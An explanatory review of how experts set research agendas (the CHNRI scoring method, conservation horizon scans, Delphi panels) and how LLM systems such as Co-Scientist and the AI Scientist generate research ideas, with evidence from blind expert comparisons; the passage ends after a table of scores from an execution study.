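# Using Large Language Models to Generate Research Agendas and Strategic Foresight: Evidence on Usefulness and Limits

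## What is a research agenda, and how do experts set one?

A research agenda is a ranked or structured set of questions that a field, a funder or a team plans to pursue over several years. Health agencies, conservation bodies and governments draw up agendas because researchers propose far more work than anyone can pay for. Strategic foresight, a closely related activity, is the organised study of possible futures to inform present decisions. Its practitioners write scenarios, consult panels of experts and run horizon scans, which are systematic searches for early signs of little-noticed developments that could matter later. In the last few years, researchers have begun to use large language models for parts of this work.

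A large language model (LLM, or "model" for short) is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to continue and produce text. The training data stop at a date called the training cutoff, and a model on its own has little or no information about work that came out later. Retrieval software fills part of this gap by searching a collection of papers and adding the passages it finds to the model's input. A research agent is an LLM with tools and a multi-step procedure that let it search papers, criticise drafts and run code before it returns an answer.

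### Solving, proposing and choosing

Setting a research agenda means covering a field without large gaps, weighing very different questions against each other (such as one about a vaccine and one about a training scheme for nurses), and committing money and people to some of them at the expense of the rest. It is broader than proposing a research idea, which means finding a question and an approach to answering it, small enough for one project. Both differ from the most familiar research task, solving a posed problem, in which someone has already stated the question and it is usually clear what would count as an answer.

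AI systems have become extremely good at solving problems that people pose to them, and the clearest evidence comes from mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost of that at $100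 to $1,000, and counts 63% of the 372 results as full solutions and another 27% as special cases. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of the problems it received and fully solved about 6%, a very high rate for open research problems.

However, people chose the problems. One of the results concerns Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can determine, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. The original problem, about whole-number solutions, was on the list that David Hilbert drew up in 1900, one of the most famous research agendas. Mathematicians settled that version in 1970 and then spent decades on the version for fractions, so several generations had already judged it worth solving before the model received it.

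This kind of success does not settle whether a model can set a research agenda, for two further reasons. First, mathematics has an unusually good test of whether an answer is right, and 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. There is no comparable test of whether a question deserves five years of a field's money. Second, there is much less need to choose between problems when each attempt takes few resources. OpenAI could put all 4,000 problems to its model and publish the tenth or so that worked, but a health ministry cannot run 4,000 clinical trials to find the few that succeed.

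There are traces of problem choice inside the release. Where the model proved only a special case, it had in effect settled on a narrower statement than the one posed. Leech and colleagues also note that the solved problems include 90 from a "top 500" of open problems in mathematics, and the ranking in that list came from AI systems. So models already order questions by importance, though solving 90 of them is no test of whether the order is a good one. Mathematics benchmarks have not helped much here either. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, an analysis of a 2025 model, lists making interesting conjectures among the activities that its data could not measure. (This is a gap in measurement. It is not evidence that models make poor conjectures.)

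Some of the hostility to the release was also about the agenda. In a statement the next day, the Association for Human Mathematics objected that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" and that mathematicians have their own vision of progress, informed by the field's history (AHM, 2026). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was unimpressed, and in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) he imagined G. H. Hardy asking the self-taught Srinivasa Ramanujan who had requested all those bizarre new identities. The comparison counts against the idea that good mathematics has to be requested, but it fits the model imperfectly, because Ramanujan picked the identities himself and the model worked from a list.

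Other mathematicians have concluded that people should keep the job of choosing problems. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, would credit a paper only for what standard AI tools cannot reproduce, and puts choosing the problem first among the contributions Guo expects to remain. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, complains that the usual practice of asking what will happen to mathematics turns mathematicians into spectators. Guo and Braverman are arguing about who ought to choose, but who would choose better is a more empirical question, and studying it requires knowing how experts choose now.

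### The CHNRI method

Health research has the most explicit procedure for setting an agenda, the CHNRI method. The epidemiologist Igor Rudan led its development in 2005 and 2006 for the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative, with World Bank funding. *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)* (Rudan, 2025) describes three obstacles the method had to get around: the number of possible research ideas is infinite, nobody knows in advance which research will pay off, and people whose favourite ideas lose still have to accept the result.

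An exercise starts with a small management team, which fixes the context. It decides on the region, the population, the disease or diseases in question, the date by which the research should bring returns, and how much risk the investors will bear. It also fixes the criteria that make one idea better than another. The standard set has five:

- answerability: a study could actually answer the question
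- effectiveness: the answer would lead to an intervention that works
- deliverability: people could deliver, afford and sustain that intervention
- disease burden: the intervention could remove a large part of the existing burden
- equity: the benefits would reach disadvantaged groups

The team then invites dozens of leading experts to send in several of their best ideas each. It merges similar ideas and removes duplicates, usually leaving no more than 200. The experts independently score each idea against each criterion, answering yes (1 point), no (0) or "informed maybe" (0.5). They leave the field blank if they do not know enough to judge.

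The score for one idea on one criterion is the mean of the answers, and the research priority score (RPS) is the mean of the criterion scores. Write $s_{eic}$ for the points that expert $e$ gives idea $i$ on criterion $c$, $n_{ic}$ for the number of experts who answered, and $C$ for the number of criteria. Then

$$S_{ic} = \frac{1}{n_{ic}} \sum_{e} s_{eic}, \qquad \mathrm{RPS}_i = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{c=1}^{C} S_{ic}.$$

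Suppose three experts score two ideas for reducing deaths from childhood pneumonia. Idea A is a study of how to train village health workers to measure blood oxygen. Idea B is the development of a new vaccine. (The ideas and the numbers are invented.)

| Criterion | A: three experts | A: mean | B: three experts | B: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerability | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.50 |
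| Effectiveness | 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.83 | 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Deliverability | 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.17 |
| Disease burden | 0.5, 0, 1 | 0.50 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 |
| Equity | 1, 1, blank | 1.00 | 0.5, 1, 0 | 0.50 |
| **Priority score** | | **0.83** | | **0.60** |

The training study (A) scores 83% and B scores 60%. Funders or members of the public may give some criteria more weight than others, which makes the score a weighted mean. If a funder gives disease burden five times the weight of each other criterion, A falls to 69% and B rises to 78%, so the order reverses even though no expert has changed an answer. The two ideas tie at a weight of three and a third. With equal weights, an idea that every expert considers unanswerable can still score 80% if it does perfectly on the other four criteria, although research that cannot answer its question delivers none of the other benefits.

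Rudan says the score measures "collective optimism". It summarises how many experts think an idea would meet each test, so a score of 83% is not a probability of success. Scores in a typical exercise range from just above 90% to below 20%, so the procedure does distinguish between ideas.

Rudan, Yoshida and colleagues (2017), in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, reviewed the first 50 published exercises, which appeared from 2007 to 2016. The organisers approached nearly 5,000 people, and more than 3,000 of them submitted about 10,000 ideas. Slightly over half of the ideas were duplicates. In total, 2,403 scorers judged 4,282 ideas, an average of 48 scorers and 86 ideas per exercise. The duplication suggests that experts in a field propose much the same questions when asked for their best ones. It also gives real discretion to whoever merges the ideas, and the final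 table of scores does not show how they used it.

In practice, exercises often depart from the template. Two-thirds of the 50 exercises changed the criteria, and one used 13 criteria. Only 13 exercises involved outside stakeholders, so most rankings reflect the judgement of researchers and programme staff, without weights from the wider public.

The context that the management team sets before scoring strongly influences the ranking. Thirty-seven of the 50 exercises had a time limit of ten years for results, and ten had an even shorter limit. Research on delivering existing treatments often ranked highest, particularly for low- and middle-income countries. Basic research ranked high only where the time frame was longer than ten years and hardly any effective treatment existed, as with dementia. Rudan and colleagues think it very likely that a time frame of 20 or 30 years, with a less deadly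 disease, would have moved priorities towards discovery and development. Anyone who asks a model for "the top priorities in child health" without stating a time frame, a population and a tolerance for risk is leaving out context that shapes the answer.

Rudan and colleagues also distinguish questions by size. A research avenue is a broad direction, a research option corresponds to a five-year programme, and a research idea corresponds to a typical article. Agenda-setting exercises mostly collect and score the smaller items. These items become an agenda only when they are listed in one table and scored on the same criteria within the same context.

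### Horizon scans and the Delphi method

CHNRI experts rank questions that they already consider important. Horizon scanners instead look for developments that their colleagues have not yet noticed, and they exclude well-known problems, however serious. The longest-running series of scans covers nature conservation. For the 17th annual scan, *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* (Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, 2026), 26 scientists, practitioners and policymakers scored 96 candidate issues, discussed the 35 highest-ranked at a workshop and chose 15. Each issue had to be little known or poorly understood among conservationists, and either novel or about to have a much greater impact.

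The environmental news site Mongabay describes several of the 15. Drones that trail optical fibre, a product of recent wars, leave behind kilometres of plastic cable that entangles animals. Appetite-suppressing drugs may reduce demand for beef and so ease pressure to clear land for pasture. Tiny machine-learning devices can identify species in remote places without an internet connection, but they discard whatever they do not classify as relevant, so nobody can recheck the raw recordings. The panel left out two large threats, the decline of environmental data systems and shrinking conservation funding, because both are already under way.

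A scan identifies issues that could go into an agenda, but the panel does not turn them into research questions or commit money to studying them. A funder who took the fibre-optic cable issue seriously would still have to decide what to study about it and what other work to give up.

The panels use a version of the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963. Experts give their judgements anonymously over repeated rounds, and between rounds they receive feedback on the group's views. The purpose is to pool knowledge without letting the most senior or most talkative person decide. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* (Seymour, Tolley and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how this works in practice.

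Fourteen specialists spent about four months looking for issues. They read journals, policy documents and industry reports and asked their professional networks. Each submitted three or four issues, 51 in all. The organisers prepared the list in four random orders, because people tire towards the end of 51 items. Every participant then scored every issue out of 1,000, with high marks for unfamiliar or fast-growing issues and low marks for familiar or unlikely ones. Participants could not give two issues the same score, so each person's scores formed a ranking, and the organisers added up the ranks to get a shortlist of 24.

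The group next met online for seven hours and spent ten minutes on each issue. For each one, two participants who had not proposed it acted as "cynics" and criticised it in depth. The group did not learn who the cynics were or who had proposed what, and the proposer never spoke first. Participants added one issue they thought vital. Everyone then scored all 25 issues again, alone. The group merged overlapping issues among the top 12, which left ten.

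The second private scoring distinguishes this from an ordinary committee, because people who hear the arguments can change their minds without doing so in front of a senior colleague. Standard CHNRI scoring has no such discussion and relies instead on the number of independent scorers, so a scorer may never hear a decisive objection to an idea. A Delphi panel is small, so its results depend heavily on who is on it. Eleven of the 14 South African panellists had university posts, and four had taken part in the previous scan in 2020.

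### The experts' own record

How much it means for a model to match or beat an expert panel depends on how good the panel is. There is less evidence on the quality of expert panels than the popularity of these methods would suggest.

Participation is one of the stronger points. The initial response rate across the first 50 CHNRI exercises was above 60%, which is respectable for an unpaid request to busy people. Even so, single exercises have often had few scorers. Rudan reports that rankings become very stable at 45 to 55 scorers, but the first national exercise, in South Africa, had six. In 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) ran five exercises on the main causes of child death, with between 13 and 45 scorers each, so even the largest only just reached that range. Their broad message was probably robust, since all five largely favoured research on making better use of existing treatments.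 The exact order of neighbouring items in their tables is less reliable. Even a stable ranking can be wrong, because a large group can agree very consistently on something false.

A horizon scan is easier to check in hindsight, because its issues are specific and can be revisited years later. The first global conservation scan, in 2009, picked 15 issues. A decade later, five had become major global issues and six more had grown in importance, according to a review cited by Seymour and colleagues. But the review came from within the scanning programme, and the figure of 11 out of 15 covers only issues that the panel selected. To judge whether the selection added anything, we would also need to know what happened to the issues the panel dropped. Many environmental pressures have grown since 2009, and some of the rejected issues presumably grew with them.

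Counting correct predictions may also be the wrong way to judge a scan. When the conservation scanners reviewed their 2016 list, they found that artificial intelligence, then peripheral to their field, had become part of routine monitoring. Another of their concerns, unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean, had partly failed to materialise because governments reached agreements to prevent it. A warning that leads to such agreements is useful even if it makes the forecast partly wrong, though the look-back does not establish whether the scan influenced them. Mongabay accordingly describes the aim of scanning as preparedness rather than accuracy. That is reasonable, but it makes failure hard to recognise, because an issue that never materialises can always be counted as one for which people were prepared.

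An obvious test of a priority list is whether it changes what gets funded. After its five exercises, the WHO invited 40 representatives of funding organisations to Geneva and showed them the ten highest-ranked priorities for each cause of death. Sixteen of them, on condition of anonymity, ranked the items by how likely their own agencies were to fund them and divided a hypothetical $100 accordingly. Average ranks ranged from 3.7 to 7.2 on a scale from 1 to 10, and average allocations from $2.50 to $20.10, compared with $10 per item under an even split. Some of the ideas that researchers considered the best 5% therefore had little appeal to funders, who also differed among themselves. Rudan concluded that organisers should involve funders early and treat attractiveness to funders as a separate criterion.

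Nobody at the meeting took on any obligation, and it is much less clear what agencies spent afterwards. Rudan writes that the WHO exercises "directed global funding for priority research". The same article reports that the meeting concluded it would be even harder to track the method's influence on funding decisions than to get funders to engage with it. Rudan invented the method, and supporting the claim of influence would require comparing spending before and after the exercises, ideally against spending on diseases that had no such exercise. Rudan was also lead author on the 2017 review, which states that the effectiveness of different approaches to priority setting "is very difficult to evaluate".

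A model whose ranking agrees with a CHNRI table has matched the considered opinion of several dozen specialists. That standard is demanding and is the best available in most fields, but nobody has yet shown that research chosen this way produces better results than research chosen another way.

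## How do language-model systems turn a literature into research proposals?

Language-model systems write research proposals using what the model learned in training and, usually, a handful of papers, whereas a CHNRI exercise collects ideas from dozens of people who have worked in a field for years. Almost all of these systems produce single research ideas rather than whole agendas.

### Concept networks

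Programs suggested research topics long before LLMs. *ResearchAgent* (Baek, Jauhar and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to literature-based discovery, which Don Swanson introduced in 1986. It aimed to find a link between two concepts that nobody had yet connected, such as a disease and a compound that might treat it.

Later researchers turned this into a prediction problem. They built networks of scientific concepts, linking any two that appeared together in a paper's title or abstract. A program then learned from past versions of the network to predict which unlinked pairs would become linked. *Predicting Research Trends with Semantic and Neural Networks* (2019) did this for 6,368 concepts in quantum physics, which form about 20 million pairs. It tested the approach by using the 2002 network to predict which links would appear by 2007, and the accuracy was high. *Predicting the Future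 of AI with AI* (2022) describes a competition to do the same for AI research. *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs* (2024) instead predicted which untried pairs would attract many citations.

These programs score every pair of concepts in a field on one scale, so their coverage is complete, unlike that of the LLM systems that followed. But someone still has to work out what to ask about each pair and how to study it. LLM systems have largely replaced these programs because they can write out a problem, a method and a test. Some hybrids still use concept networks. ResearchAgent looks up related concepts in one, and Deep Ideation, a system that *MIRAI* (2026) describes, guides the model with a map of the keywords that papers share.

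### From papers to a proposal

Most LLM systems follow roughly the same sequence: choose papers, compress them, generate candidate ideas, check them against earlier work, criticise and revise them, rank them, and write them up.

The first step is to choose the seed papers that the model starts from. ResearchAgent takes one core paper and adds papers connected to it by citations, keeping those whose abstracts are most similar to the core paper's. Baek and colleagues used only core papers with more than 20 citations, because human researchers tend to build on influential work. The demonstration in *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies* (2026) starts from a topic instead. A model plans the searches and checks the results for relevance, and the user then picks a paper from the list. Either way, much of the choice of problem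 happens before the model has written anything. A citation threshold is a particularly bad filter for agenda setting, since a neglected problem may have no highly cited paper to start from.

Systems next condense the papers, which are often too long to supply in full. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, ran five designs on the same seed papers and initially gave each one only five titles and abstracts. The original Agent Laboratory can also open the full text. Abstracts rarely mention failed experiments or the reasons for dropping an earlier version of the idea. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) makes the related criticism that current systems represent only part of the reasoning that takes a researcher from one version of an idea to the next.

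ResearchAgent tries to add back some breadth with a store of concepts from the titles and abstracts of about 50,000 papers. It suggests concepts that are absent from the chosen papers but tend to occur alongside the concepts in them. If the chosen papers contain concepts $e_1, \dots, e_n$, an outside concept $e$ gets the score

$$\mathrm{score}(e) = P(e) \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(e_j \mid e),$$

where $P(e)$ is how common $e$ is in the store and $P(e_j \mid e)$ is how often $e_j$ turns up given that $e$ does. The highest-scoring concepts go into the prompt. In one case the store contributed CRISPR and a reference panel of fruit-fly genomes, and the model proposed a study connecting genetic variability with gene editing. The formula multiplies probabilities, so a concept that has never appeared with one of the $e_j$ scores zero unless the software adjusts for missing counts. It therefore favours near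 neighbours over really distant fields.

The gain from the store was modest. Adding relevant concepts raised the average score of the generated problems from 4.35 to 4.52 out of 5, but adding random concepts also raised it, to 4.41. References showed the same pattern (4.26 with none, 4.35 with random ones, 4.52 with relevant ones). So about a third of the benefit came from giving the model any extra material, though differences this small could partly be noise.

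The model then writes candidate proposals, often many of them. *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025) prints a prompt that specifies a fixed number of different ideas, lists earlier ideas to avoid, and includes the line "we love unhinged ideas that sound crazy". It also specifies "important problems that are well recognized in the field". Horizon scans do nearly the opposite, since panellists give lower scores to whatever their colleagues already know. Generating proposals adds knowledge from the model's training that none of the chosen papers contains, but it can also add false statements.

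A search for prior work can catch some repetition. The AI Scientist queries Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and discards ideas that are too close to published ones. This adds evidence from outside the model, but an idea that several groups tried and never published because it failed will look new in the search, even though an experienced researcher would often know about it.

Criticism usually comes from a model with a different prompt. ResearchAgent uses 15 such reviewers, five each for the problem, the method and the experiment, and each reviewer judges one criterion. To bring them closer to human judgement, Baek and colleagues had the model write a description of each criterion based on ten ideas that people had scored. Scores rose over the first rounds of revision and levelled off after three. This may be because criticism mostly brings out problems the model can already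 detect in its own draft. Further rounds add no facts about the world unless the system also searches again or runs an experiment.

Ranking and writing up mainly remove information. The final proposal has a title, an abstract and a list of experiments, but it leaves out the losing candidates and the reasons they lost. Another model can also overrate a polished text. *Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared automated and human reviews of complete papers produced by its system, and found that automated reviewers gave an average score of 6.1 out of 10, while human reviewers gave 3.8.

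### Five designs

The main designs differ in what happens after the first draft. Tang and Yang compare them and publish examples of what each design produced from the same seed papers. One set of five seed papers was about how neural networks for graphs (data made of nodes and links) can relate nodes that are far apart.

| Design | Procedure in Tang and Yang's runs | Proposal from the same five papers, simplified |
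|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | One call to the model | Replace one part of a random-walk method with polynomial attention |
| AI Scientist | Five rounds of literature search, self-criticism and revision | Process random walks with a different kind of sequence model to save memory |
| ResearchAgent | Problem, then method, then experiment, with validators scoring each | Combine random walks, polynomial attention, local message passing and a matrix of label relations |
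| Agent Laboratory | Up to eight steps of dialogue between a "postdoc" and a "PhD student" | Add a polynomial diffusion layer to classic graph networks |
| Co-Scientist | Competing hypotheses, pairwise comparison, revision of the best | Adjust the mix of random walks, diffusion and message passing for each node |

All five proposals keep the seed papers' problem, and most of their components come directly from those papers. The more elaborate procedures mainly combined these components in more complicated ways. This is one example out of 219,655 ideas, but it fits Tang and Yang's overall finding that the generated ideas are more concentrated than human papers in the same areas.

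The original systems are more elaborate than these versions. In *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), people supply a broad direction and a template, which is working code for a small machine-learning experiment. The model builds an archive of ideas, each with a plan and the model's own scores for interestingness, novelty and feasibility, and each new prompt includes the archive so far. The system then runs the experiments, revises its plan up to five times based on the results, and writes a paper, all for less than $15. In practice, an idea has to be testable by editing the template's code, which rules out most of the questions a field might care about, although Lu and colleagues describe the system as free to explore any direction from the template.

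ResearchAgent is unusual in choosing the research problem in a separate step. It first derives a problem from the literature, then a method from the problem and the literature, and finally an experiment from all three. The later steps take the problem as given, so the system can still produce an excellent method for a trivial problem. Tang and Yang ran ResearchAgent with an empty list of outside concepts, which removed one of its main sources of breadth.

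In the original Agent Laboratory, a person supplies the research idea, and the "PhD student" and "postdoc" agents discuss how to carry it out before other agents write the code and the report. Tang and Yang used this planning discussion on its own to generate ideas. The prompts for that discussion specify both a very simple experiment and an idea that is "very innovative and unlike anything seen before", which are hard to achieve together.

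Google's Co-Scientist system, built on its Gemini models, has a supervisor agent that breaks a scientist's goal into steps and assigns them to six other agents (Google DeepMind, *Co-Scientist*, 2026). The generation agent proposes hypotheses, the proximity agent groups similar ones so that the search covers more ground, and the reflection agent reviews them for correctness and novelty. The ranking agent runs a tournament among the hypotheses, and the evolution agent combines and refines the top-ranked ones. The meta-review agent summarises the debates and writes the final proposal. Most of the computation goes into checking hypotheses against literature and data, including databases of proteins and drug-like molecules. Tang and Yang reimplemented the system from its published description, so their results may understate what Google's own version can do.

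### How the tournament works

Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. Two hypotheses meet, the model simulates a debate between them, and one wins. If their ratings are $R_A$ and $R_B$, the standard Elo formula gives the expected result for A as

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}},$$

and after the match A's rating becomes

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A),$$

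where $S_A$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets how far one result can move a rating.

Suppose hypothesis A has a rating of 1200, hypothesis B has 1300 and $K$ is 32. A's expected result is 0.36. If A wins, it gains 32 × 0.64 = 20.5 points and rises to 1220.5, while B drops to 1279.5. If B wins, it gains only 11.5 points from A, because it was already the favourite. Over many matches, the ratings settle into a ranking without every pair of hypotheses having to be compared, which matters when there are hundreds of them.

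Google DeepMind compares the tournament to AlphaGo, its Go-playing program. The analogy is limited because the rules of Go determine who wins a game, while a language model judges which hypothesis wins a match. An Elo rating therefore measures how often the model favours a hypothesis over the others in the pool. If the model consistently overrates fashionable mechanisms, more matches will make the ratings more stable but won't correct the error. The ratings are also relative, so one hypothesis will rank highest even if all of them are weak.

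### Co-Scientist in the laboratory

The best-known test of Co-Scientist concerns how genes move between bacteria. Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, have a head full of DNA and a tail that attaches to the target and determines which species the phage can enter. O'Hare explains in *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* that a family of genetic parasites called cf-PICIs can build heads but not tails, yet they occur in more than 200 bacterial species. José Penadés, Tiago Dias da Costa and colleagues at Imperial College London found that the parasites reach so many species by taking tails from unrelated phages, including phages that infect other species.

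Before publishing this, the team asked Co-Scientist how cf-PICIs spread across so many species. According to Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, they chose a question they had already answered because a new hypothesis might take years to validate. Co-Scientist returned its suggestions after two days. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) reports that the top-ranked hypothesis matched the experimental result, and that some of the other four hypotheses the team assessed opened new lines of work in their laboratories. The second result is more relevant to agenda setting, but it is the judgement of a team that includes Google staff.

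Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that the scientists gave the models the research question, the introduction to the team's paper and its list of references. The system then produced the hypotheses, the arguments for them and the ranking.

Critics have focused on how much of the answer was already in the literature. ArnoldIT's *Google AI* (2025) relays the objection that the system's input included a 2023 paper by Penadés's team that contained a version of the hypothesis. That paper had already reported that these elements steal phage tails. At the time, the team thought the elements could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell, and it later discovered that they can also pick up tails floating outside the cell. The system therefore only had to extend tail theft beyond a limit that the human experts had assumed, and it may have done so simply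 by missing the limit. Penadés has said that all the pieces had been published in different places and that the system put them together.

The result is good evidence that Co-Scientist can combine published findings into a correct and specific hypothesis, which is how many human hypotheses arise too. It is much weaker evidence of originality. The popular comparison of two days with a decade, as in Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days*, is also misleading, because much of the team's time went into experiments that would have been necessary even with the hypothesis.

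The liver fibrosis case has a stronger design in one respect, because researchers did not know the result when the system made its suggestions. Dolan (2025), in *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, reports that Co-Scientist proposed drugs that might reduce liver scarring, and that some had significant anti-fibrotic effects in a laboratory model of the disease. However, ArnoldIT also reports the criticism that people had already studied these drugs for liver fibrosis. If that is right, the experiment shows that the system can pick promising candidates, but is weaker evidence that it can find ones specialists have overlooked.

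In May 2026, *Nature* published the main Co-Scientist paper and a paper on Robin, a system from the nonprofit FutureHouse that can also evaluate data from certain kinds of experiments. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) notes that both groups present only biological data and "largely straightforward hypotheses" that a given drug will work for a given disease. Such hypotheses are useful and relatively cheap to test, but they are very different from the questions in a CHNRI table, such as whether to study a vaccine or the training of health workers.

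Outside researchers have had little chance to check any of this. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons that the original study was "more of a showcase paper" and needed so many resources that scientists would have to work with Google to replicate it. Google DeepMind has since announced a tool that gives individual researchers access, which should make independent tests easier.

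### One good idea for a given goal

All of these systems start from a topic, code template, core paper or goal chosen by a person. Co-Scientist users type a few sentences giving a goal and a preferred output format, and get back a report of tens or hundreds of pages, according to a news feature in Nature. Within that goal, the system looks for the proposal that scores best on criteria such as novelty and feasibility, which are a proxy for results. *MIRAI* notes that hardly anyone has tried to optimise generated ideas explicitly for later academic impact.

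A research portfolio requires a different objective because the value of funding one project depends on what else is funded. A funder wants the set $S$ with the highest joint value $V(S)$ that fits the budget, and $V(S)$ is generally not the sum of the individual scores. Two nearly identical vaccine studies might both score 0.9, but the second adds little once the first is funded, so a study of health-worker training that scores 0.7 may be a better use of the money. The human CHNRI method has the same weakness because it also scores ideas one at a time, but a management team sets a common context and the funder can see the whole list.

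Some systems try to generate ideas that differ from one another. Co-Scientist's proximity agent does this within a goal, and *Nova* (2024) plans its literature searches to make a set of ideas more novel and diverse. A diverse set of ideas may still not cover the needs of a field or fit a budget, and no published system appears to be designed to produce a balanced portfolio or a field-wide agenda.

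Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, a survey of such systems, expect people to remain central to framing problems. Present designs come close to requiring this for technical reasons. A funder could run Co-Scientist on 50 goals and get 50 leading hypotheses, but would have to choose the goals first. The funder also could not use the Elo ratings to divide money between those hypotheses, because ratings from separate tournaments have no common scale.

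## Are model-written research ideas as good as experts' ideas?

Experts who read short proposals without knowing who wrote them rated model-written ideas about as highly as other experts' ideas overall, and higher on novelty. After researchers spent months carrying out some of these ideas, ratings of the model-written ones fell slightly below those of the experts' ideas. Newer models write much better proposals than the model used in those two studies, but no published study appears to have repeated the full test with them. This evidence concerns single research ideas, so it applies only indirectly to research agendas.

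### The 2024 blind review

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, ran the first large comparison of research ideas from a model and from experts. They recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Forty-nine of them wrote one idea each and 79 reviewed ideas (24 people did both, but nobody reviewed their own). Every idea had to concern prompting, which means improving a language model's results by changing its instructions, without retraining it. Si and colleagues chose this topic because such projects are cheap and they wanted ideas that people could later carry out.

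They controlled for topic and writing style so that the comparison would be between ideas. Each writer chose one of seven topics, such as factuality or social bias, and the system produced an idea on the same topic. All proposals followed one template, with a method, a step-by-step experiment plan and a fallback plan. A model then rewrote them in a uniform style, and Si checked by hand that the human ideas had kept their content. In a small test, expert judges could not tell human and model ideas apart (they were right 50% of the time).

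The system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from mid-2024. For each topic, it retrieved papers, wrote 4,000 short candidate ideas, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. Reviewers saw the system's top picks and a second set that Si picked by hand from the same pool. The two sets shared only 17 of their 49 ideas.

| Mean score (1–10) | Expert ideas | Model ideas, model's ranking | Model ideas, picked by a person |
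|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The model's ideas had a significant lead in novelty in three statistical tests, including one that only compared scores from the same reviewer. They scored lower on feasibility, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance. On the overall score, only the hand-picked set had a significant lead, in two of the three tests, and that lead is partly due to the person who picked the ideas.

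The reviewers' written comments were less favorable to the model's ideas. Many of its proposals were vague about implementation. For example, a reviewer asked how to compute the weighted sum in a step that one proposal called "Constellation Formation". Others used datasets that did not fit the question, left out obvious baselines (the existing methods that a new one has to beat), or assumed that a model can reliably flag its own false statements. One proposal called for retraining BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, although the prompt had asked for feasible projects. Reviewers found the human ideas better grounded but often incremental, and one wrote that an idea was not a breakthrough "but it will probably work".

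Reviewers gave little weight to feasibility. Their overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73) but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10). A funder who used the same review form would tend to favor exciting and novel projects even when they were less feasible.

Reviewers also disagreed a lot. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half to find the top and bottom quarter of ideas, and checked whether the other half agreed. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Agreement on the same measure was 66% for the NeurIPS 2021 conference and 71.9% for language-model papers submitted to ICLR 2024, another machine-learning conference, where reviewers could see experimental results. An average over 49 ideas can still be fairly reliable despite this disagreement, but the score of any one idea is very weak evidence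 of its quality.

There was much less variety in the model's output than its volume suggests. Of the 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct, even though the prompt listed earlier titles to avoid, and the number of new ideas levelled off as the system kept going. Two hundred is still more than the 86 ideas that experts score in an average CHNRI exercise. The limit is mainly a problem for the hope that quality will keep rising with the number of attempts. (The count may also be generous, since the software removed only close matches in meaning.)

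### Carrying out the ideas

A reviewer of a proposal has to guess whether the method would work. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested ideas by paying 43 researchers to carry out one each, 19 from experts and 24 from the model.

The researchers, who had published about 15 papers each on average, named the topics they preferred. Each then received a random idea on one of those topics, without being told whether an expert or a model had written it. They had three months to carry out the project and spent 103 hours on it on average. They could refine the experiments but not change the proposed method. Each delivered working code and a short paper. The 58 reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews.

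| Mean score (1–10) | Expert ideas, before | Expert ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

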